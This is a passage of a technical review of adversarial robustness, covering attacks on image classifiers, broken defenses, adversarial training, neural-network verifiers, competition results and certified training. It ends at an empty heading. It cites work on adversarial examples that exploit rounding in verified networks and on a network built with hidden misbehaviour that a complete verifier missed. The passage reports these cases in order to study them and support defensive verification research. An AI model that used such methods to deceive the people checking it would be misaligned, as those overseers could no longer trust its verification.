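# Provable defenses against adversarial attacks, and the results that rule them out

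## What would it mean to settle adversarial robustness?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the exact results concern image recognition, where research on the problem in neural networks began. The same problem now arises for language models, where the attacker writes text instead of changing pixels. For some classes of attack, researchers have built defenses and mathematically proved that no attack in the class can succeed against them. For other classes, they have proved that no defense of a given kind can exist. Many defenses are covered by neither kind of proof, and the only evidence for them is that they have withstood the attacks tried so far.

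### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a row of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and returns a word such as "cat" or "truck". Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them held back for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

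Modern classifiers are neural networks, chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the error between the network's output and the correct label as a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Calculating the gradient gives this direction. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, calculate the gradient for the image's pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

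Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did roughly this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named the results adversarial examples. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that the network assigned l to x + r. They found one for every sample they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image network, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.65% of the brightness range.

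Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool a network. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the network still got 51% right. Chosen changes about one sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. So the network is vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which a search finds easily but random noise almost never does. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so keeping a model secret protects it only partly.

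Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, moving every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each change is too small to see, but the effects of thousands of them add up. They used this reasoning to derive a fast attack that needs only one gradient step.

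### What a threat model must specify

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which must specify what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and what counts as a successful attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what an attacker may or may not have access to: the model's architecture and weights, the training method and data, any randomness used at test time, and queries to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model. The paper also rejects artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, since a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. An attack can count as successful if it produces any wrong label, or only if it produces a particular one. Producing a particular label is harder, so a defense that prevents every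 wrong label makes the stronger claim.

The allowed changes form the perturbation set, which researchers usually define with a norm, a measure of size. For example, suppose an attacker changes the brightness of four grey pixels from 100, 150, 200 and 50 to 108, 142, 208 and 58, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L-infinity norm of this change is the largest change to any pixel, 8. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(8² + 8² + 8² + 8²) = 16. If the attacker instead adds 16 to only one pixel, the L2 norm is still 16, but the L-infinity norm doubles to 16. An L-infinity limit of 8 therefore allows the first change but not the second, while an L2 limit of 16 allows both.

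Papers usually rescale brightness to between 0 and 1, so 8 levels become 8/255, or about 0.031, which is the usual L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10. The usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, enough to change one value by 127 levels or all 3,072 values by about two levels each.

Robust accuracy is then a worst case over the perturbation set S. For n test images x with correct labels y,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\in S\big],\qquad S=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255\}.$$

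The bracket equals 1 if the classifier f stays correct under every allowed change δ, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this by trying every change, because with 17 possible levels for each of a photograph's 3,072 values, the number of altered versions has nearly 3,800 digits.

Researchers can bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack that succeeds on a quarter of the test images proves that robust accuracy is at most 75%, though a better attack might lower that bound. The lower bound comes from certificates. A certificate is a proof for one image that no allowed change alters its label, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. Robust accuracy lies between the two bounds, and papers on certified training such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) report both.

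### Why testing was not enough

The usual evidence for a defense has been that its designers attacked it and failed, but this evidence turned out to be weak. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the defense disrupted the calculation attackers use to find them. They broke six of these seven completely and one partly, under the threat model each defense's designers had chosen.

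Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding changes in steps, so it has no usable gradient. Its designers combined it with training on attacked images and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding when running the network forwards and a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, which is worse than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. The original results had already contained a warning sign. Images crafted against a different network cut accuracy further, to 67%, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without.

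Another of the seven defenses resized and padded each image at random. The strongest attack its designers tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings and reduced accuracy to zero.

Designers learned from this and began to run adaptive attacks, which are built against the specific defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented thirteen more published defenses whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is a problem for benchmarks, which are fixed lists of attacks.

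One working attack refutes a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack works, which no amount of testing can do. This is why researchers are interested in certified defenses, whose proofs cover every perturbation in a given set, including those found by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The defense that lasted

Adversarial training is the main exception to this history. It trains the network on attacked images and solves, approximately,

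$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. In the recipe of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, each training image starts with a random allowed change. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that makes the loss worse, and clips the total change back to 8/255. After ten such steps it updates the weights so that the network gives the attacked image its original label. The attack makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. It also finds only some bad change, not necessarily the worst, so the finished network has no guarantee.

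Still, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy against the attacks of Athalye and colleagues at perturbations of up to 0.031, and they could not invalidate its designers' claims. Later gains came largely from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with 300 million synthetic training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the best score from 73.71% to 75.28% by modifying an already trained network to replace internal values close to their average with the average itself. The substitution has zero gradient in that band, so part of the gain may come from making the attacker's search harder rather than making the model safer.

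*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed for 8/255 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, and found that 75.28% is still the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks. The average is 53.44%. The top model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

Two papers from 2026 report higher robust accuracy under other protocols. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4%, measured with a purpose-built set of attacks on a design that Wang says obfuscates gradients. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, but accuracy dropped to 70.59% when they tested images crafted against an ordinary network. The same symptom exposed the weakness of thermometer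 encoding eight years earlier. This result means the model's robust accuracy cannot be above about 71%, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

### Three tests for a closed threat model

We can reasonably call a threat model closed when some defense against it has a proof that covers every allowed attack, has stood up to scrutiny, and leaves the defended model accurate enough to be useful.

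Adversarial training does not cover every attack, however high its score. Neither does a proof about a smaller set of changes than the attacker can make. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that certificates for norm-limited changes are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image. They also warn that a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within some distance, so an image that an attacker has already altered can hold a valid certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured on test images whose correct labels are known, but a system in use has no such labels to check against.

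Even a defense with a proof needs scrutiny. The proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a description of the model, which may differ from the program that actually runs. A new defense has therefore not yet earned much trust if nobody has tried to find flaws in it, even if it comes with a proof.

A provable defense must also be accurate to be useful, since a program that answers "cat" to every picture is certifiably robust on every input at any distance but is right only one time in ten on CIFAR-10. How much accuracy is enough depends on the task, but 100% is the wrong target at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack levels off near 90%, because in the remaining cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Their projections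 for increasingly large adversarially trained networks level off at about the same accuracy.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle both images and text. But such systems face many threat models at once, and one can be settled without settling the rest.

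### Impossible, out of reach for one method, or merely not done yet

When a threat model is not closed, the reason may be an impossibility result, a method barrier or just a record of failed attempts, and these justify very different conclusions.

An impossibility result is a theorem that no defense can succeed under stated assumptions. For example, if an attacker can change every brightness value by up to 128 levels out of 255, any photograph can be turned into the same uniform grey. Any label a classifier gives that grey picture is wrong for nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, so no classifier can have robust accuracy above 10% on that dataset under this threat model. The argument depends entirely on the size of the allowed change, and it fails when the limit is 8 levels.

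A method barrier is a theorem showing that one family of defenses cannot succeed. One way to prove robustness is to bound the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a network can stretch distances only a little, a small change in the input cannot change the output label. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, explain that standard self-attention, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant. A proof that relies on such a constant for the attention layers therefore cannot cover an unmodified language model over all inputs. This does not rule out changing the attention operation or proving robustness in some other way.

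Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses. Each break is conclusive about that defense and a good reason to distrust similar ones, but it doesn't rule out any other defense. In 2018, a reader who extrapolated from the seven broken defenses in a group of nine would have dismissed adversarial training too, which was in the same group and survived the same attackers. The growing list of broken defenses for language models is also this weaker kind of evidence, however long it gets.

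## Can a finished network be checked against every allowed input?

Formal verification, the most direct way to get a certificate, calculates what a trained network can output over the whole perturbation set. It doesn't change the network, so in principle it could determine whether any existing model is robust on a given image.

Most of the work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a ReLU to the result. The neuron is active if that result is positive and inactive if it is negative. Verification is difficult because allowed changes to the input can switch many neurons on or off in real networks. If no neuron could switch, the network would reduce to one weighted sum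 per output, and finding the largest value of each sum would be easy.

### The query

A verifier receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. For a photograph of a cat, the set might contain every image within 8/255 of the original, and the condition would be that "cat" scores higher than the other nine classes. The verifier searches for an input that violates the condition. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the photograph has a certificate, but it may run out of time before doing either.

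A sound verifier never approves a false property, and a complete one decides every query given enough time. The fastest verifiers are sound but incomplete.

Each certificate covers only one image, so a system in use would need to run the verifier again for every image it receives. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, by comparing two copies of a network to check whether similar inputs could ever produce very different outputs. They managed this only for small networks.

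### Bounding the output

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad -1\le x_1,x_2\le 1.$$

Suppose we want to prove that y always stays below 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. The sum a = x₁ + x₂ and the difference b = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so after the ReLU each lies between 0 and 2. This gives y ≤ 4, which is true but too weak to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, even though a reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and b only if x₂ = −1.

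Linear relaxation keeps some of this connection. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both neurons gives y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4, but it still does not prove the property.

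CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, does the same for deep networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's neurons with their lines until only the input values remain. It needs lower lines as well as upper ones, because a negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

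### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by considering the two states of a neuron separately. In the example's first branch, a ≤ 0, so the first neuron outputs zero and y = ReLU(b). This is at most 2, and the branch is finished.

If a ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs a. The line for the second neuron gives y ≤ a + b/2 + 1, and this bound still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier splits the second neuron too. With b ≥ 0, y = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. With b ≤ 0, y = a = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The true maximum is therefore 2, so y stays below 2.5.

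Once every neuron in a branch has a fixed state, the network is linear there and the bound is exact, so the method is complete. But there may be many branches to check, because a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The verifier can drop a whole group of combinations as soon as a bound is good enough, as it did here for a ≤ 0.

### Why exact checking is hard in the worst case

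Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for all of them would also give a fast algorithm for thousands of other hard problems. Their proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

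Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. A single ReLU then computes the clause:

$$c=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-p-q-(1-r)\big)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(r-p-q).$$

The clause fails only if p and q are false and r is true, and then c = 1 − 1 = 0. In the other seven cases the ReLU outputs zero and c = 1, even if several parts of the clause are true. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. Some input brings the total to n if and only if the formula has a solution.

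A network accepts fractions, so the query must also restrict each input to 0 or 1. It can do this by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for every variable, since that quantity is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The expression Katz and colleagues print for this step also allows ½, but this is easy to fix and the theorem still holds.

So no algorithm can decide every query about every ReLU network in time polynomial in the network's size, unless P = NP, which few researchers believe. But the theorem rules out no defense, because it concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a defender chooses which network to build. It also allows fast verifiers that are sound but sometimes fail to decide.

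In Katz and colleagues' experiments, the search was much smaller than the worst case. They tested prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, but the search often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs to settle the states of the rest.

The difficulty also depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the input. For one input to one of these networks, Katz and colleagues proved robustness in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01. The proof took 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1.

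### The convex relaxation barrier

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so researchers hoped that better relaxations would make it unnecessary. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested the limits of this approach in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that many published verifiers, including CROWN, were versions of one scheme, which encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). The tightest such region is a triangle, so no verifier in the scheme can give a tighter bound than one that uses a triangle for every neuron. In the two-neuron example, triangles give the same bound as before, 3, because z/2 + 1 is already the triangle's upper edge.

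Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds the scheme allows, for networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. These bounds were only slightly better than those from a method that needs far less computation. The smallest change that let an attack succeed was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the relaxation could prove. For some networks they also had exact answers from a complete verifier, and the optimal relaxation did not come much closer to those either, so a large part of the gap came from weak proofs.

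This is a method barrier for relaxations that treat neurons one at a time, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame it. A triangle bounds a neuron's output using its weighted sum, while the newer relaxation uses the separate values that make up the sum. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1. Likewise, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives exactly 2, without any splitting.

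Another way is to enclose several neurons together. In the example, enclosing a and b together also gives 2, because it uses the fact that they cannot both be large at once. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* how severe the one-neuron limit is. For some simple functions of several inputs, such as the larger of two numbers, triangles cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the function.

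In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that convex relaxations remain incomplete even when they treat all the neurons in a layer jointly and as tightly as possible. In their example, the first layer of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable pairs is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0, so the relaxation cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Mao and colleagues also showed that such errors can be arbitrarily large, and that enclosing any fixed number of layers together does not eliminate them.

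Branching on the states of the two neurons in this example cuts the reachable pairs into a triangle and two line segments. Each piece is convex and none contains (1, 1), so the bound in every piece is correct. Mao and colleagues proved that dividing the input set into suitable pieces always makes their relaxation exact, and that their relaxation needs fewer pieces than one that treats neurons separately. Better relaxations still matter because they reduce the number of branches.

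### What verifiers could check in 2026

Researchers measure the field's progress in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got none for giving up, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 main benchmarks scored 100.

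α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won the 2026 competition with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) record in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

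Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, created the verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 queries, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, came third with 1,814 points, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came fourth with 1,726.

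SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, shows how much branching contributes. It runs a standard attack and then α-CROWN, and never branches. On the ACAS Xu benchmark it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

The range of networks is wide:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Queries settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft controllers | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
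| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

ACAS Xu is the clearest success. One property requires the network never to report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain positions. Some properties took days to check in 2017. The first property, about distant and slower aircraft, took an average of 2.7 hours on each of 41 networks, and Katz and colleagues' program ran out of time on four more. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. The checks can also find real faults. In 2017, one found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

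VGG-16 is over 10,000 times as large, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But the queries range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the competition's description doesn't give the size of the changes. So the result does not show that anyone can certify a network of this size at 8/255. Where the report states sizes, they are often very small. The vision transformers are tested with changes of 1/255. In a benchmark for robots that recognise objects in a room, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

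The transformers are harder to verify than VGG-16 although they have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, so network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The architecture, the size of the perturbation set and the number of neurons that can switch state probably matter more. Training also matters, but even on networks trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 selected queries.

The 94% is a share of queries that other researchers chose for a competition, usually with time limits of a few minutes or less, and some benchmarks exclude the easiest cases. It is not the share of photographs on which an ordinary image classifier is provably robust.

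Memory is another limit. Duong et al., in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divide a network into parts and verify them one after another. They assume a range for each part's inputs and refine it when the result is too imprecise. On 140 properties of seven networks, this method verified nearly seven times as many as leading verifiers.

### Can the verifier itself be wrong?

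Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder. In the competition, a false claim of this kind can be exposed only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designers planted one.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an unfinished entrant, had 955, and its author attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 were on sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, which are false alarms and less dangerous than false guarantees.

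They also miss any false proof that nobody refuted. SobolBox, for example, estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and its author describes its claims of safety as unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proved properties. ACT, which finished tenth, approved all 200 queries about the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. All of ACT's answers may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

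An earlier case on the transformer benchmark shows that the risk is real. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault in Marabou, a verifier whose developers include Katz. Marabou passed the benchmark's queries to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed when there should have been one. A rival team found the problem.

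Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) trained networks to contain counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss, and these exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The team behind α,β-CROWN contributed 60 queries of this type to the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of the year on one of them. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. Another benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them solvable, using units like those in Katz and colleagues' proof. Four tools got all 100 right.

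Rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong even when its method is correct. Most verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0 instead of 1. A neuron can therefore be active in the mathematical description and inactive in the running program. The verifier's own calculations are also rounded, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, their program did not guarantee soundness.

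Researchers have built attacks that exploit this gap. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents adversarial examples for networks that a complete verifier had approved. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) describes a network designed with hidden misbehaviour that such a verifier missed. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter most when a property holds only narrowly or when someone has built the network to deceive, which is a risk for a buyer verifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

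Some tools address part of the problem. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further and treats the network as a C program, with the rounding included. It provides 912 test cases and evaluates eight general software verifiers on them, but its largest network has 170,000 parameters, and VGG-16 has about 800 times as many.

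A more general remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. For the two-neuron example, the proof would list the three branches and the inequalities to add in each, and the checker could add them using exact fractions. It would not matter how the verifier found the branches, or whether a person or an AI wrote its code. Katz and coauthors published a method for producing such proofs in 2022, and the NeuralSAT team published another in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, accepting one of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs means trusting its code and arithmetic.

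## Can networks be trained so that the proof is cheap?

The verifiers in the previous section check networks that have already been trained. Researchers can also train a network so that its robustness is easy to prove, and they have two main ways of doing this. Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss, and nearly all work on it concerns L-infinity changes. The other method builds the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which gives an L2 certificate from a single run of the network.

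### Training on the bound

Adversarial training can miss the worst allowed change. Certified training instead lowers a number that is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. For an image x with label y,

$$L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\;\le\;L_{\text{ver}}.$$

The upper number usually comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), the method from the previous section that tracks a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. At the output, the program has a guaranteed lead m_j of the correct label over each wrong label j, which holds for every allowed change. It puts these leads into the usual loss for classifiers:

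$$L_{\text{ver}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

With a single wrong label and a guaranteed lead of 2, the loss is about 0.13. If the intervals allow the wrong label to get ahead by 1, the lead is −1 and the loss is about 1.31. Ordinary gradient descent can lower this loss. Because larger weights widen the intervals, training also shrinks the weights, which tightens the bounds but makes the network less able to fit the data.

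The method was unstable at first, so early users had to start training with no allowed change to the input and raise the limit to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

### Why a looser bound can train a better network

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) found that training with intervals could match or beat an earlier method based on linear relaxation, even though intervals give looser bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval training gave a certified accuracy of 32.0%, compared with 20.8% for the earlier method. At 2/255, both methods reached 50.0%.

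Interval training works partly because a bound only has to be tight on the network it produces. Training moves the weights towards networks on which interval bounds are tighter, so looseness on other networks matters less.

The rest depends on how the bound responds to small changes in the weights. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites earlier findings that tighter relaxations produce loss surfaces with jumps and kinks, which gradient descent handles badly. In CROWN, a jump can come from the choice of the straight line that bounds each ReLU from below. A common rule gives this line slope 1 if the neuron's upper limit is further from zero than its lower limit, and slope 0 otherwise. For a neuron with limits −1 and 0.99, the line is flat and its value at −1 is 0. If a tiny change in the weights raises the upper limit to 1.01, the value at −1 drops to −1. The gradient does not reflect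 this drop. Interval bounds involve no such choice and change continuously with the weights.

Looser bounds seem to help only when the allowed changes are large. Kaulen and colleagues compared pure interval training with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output, trying 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark. With allowed changes of 2/255, a well-tuned CROWN-IBP network reached 60.9% certified accuracy, against 56.0% for a pure interval network. At 8/255, the interval network did better, with 35.4% against 34.4%.

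### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy, so newer methods aim for a loss between the attack's number and the bound's.

SABR runs an attack to find a harmful change to the image. It then draws a small box around the attacked image, inside the allowed set, and propagates intervals for that box only. If the small box is a tenth as wide as the full one and the limit is 8/255, each pixel value moves by 0.8 levels either way instead of 8. The intervals stay much narrower but still cover the neighbourhood where the network is weakest.

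MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Setting α to 1 gives pure interval training, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training.

With either method, the training loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value no longer proves that the network is robust. The proof comes from a complete verifier, which checks the finished network over the full perturbation set. Training only has to produce a network that this verifier can check in practice.

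Mao and colleagues compared the methods on the same seven-layer network. At 2/255, MTL-IBP certified 64.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, while pure interval training certified 56.0%. MTL-IBP was also 11 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, the certified accuracies were almost equal, at 35.4% and 35.3%, but MTL-IBP was still nearly six points more accurate on unaltered images.

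### How much accuracy the proofs keep

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of six networks trained with MTL-IBP. To build it, the designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Standard accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

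| Dataset and limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide seven-layer | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide seven-layer | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
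| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide seven-layer | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the best of these networks mislabels 43% of unaltered photographs, and few applications could use such a classifier. Handwritten digits are much easier. Kaulen and colleagues reached 98.5% standard and 94.0% certified accuracy on them with pure interval training, even though each pixel could change by 30% of the brightness range.

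From 2018 to 2026, certified accuracy rose only from 32.0% to 35.5% at 8/255, but from 50.0% to 66.0% at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at larger limits had stalled, because the oldest methods, when properly tuned, still gave some of the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy.

They also found that published results are too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that the figures would be comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, results got worse for every method at 2/255 and in almost all cases at 8/255.

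The proofs also take more computation than the aim of certified training suggests. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks behind the table, and nearly half of those were on the wide network at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours without changing the comparison between networks.

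The share of proofs that need branching depends on the perturbation limit. For one published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, bounds without branching certify 51.4% of images, and complete verification raises this to 63.2%. For its counterpart at 8/255, the figures are 34.6% and 35.4%. So at 8/255 nearly all the proofs take little compute, but only about a third of images can be certified.

### Weak proofs or fragile networks?

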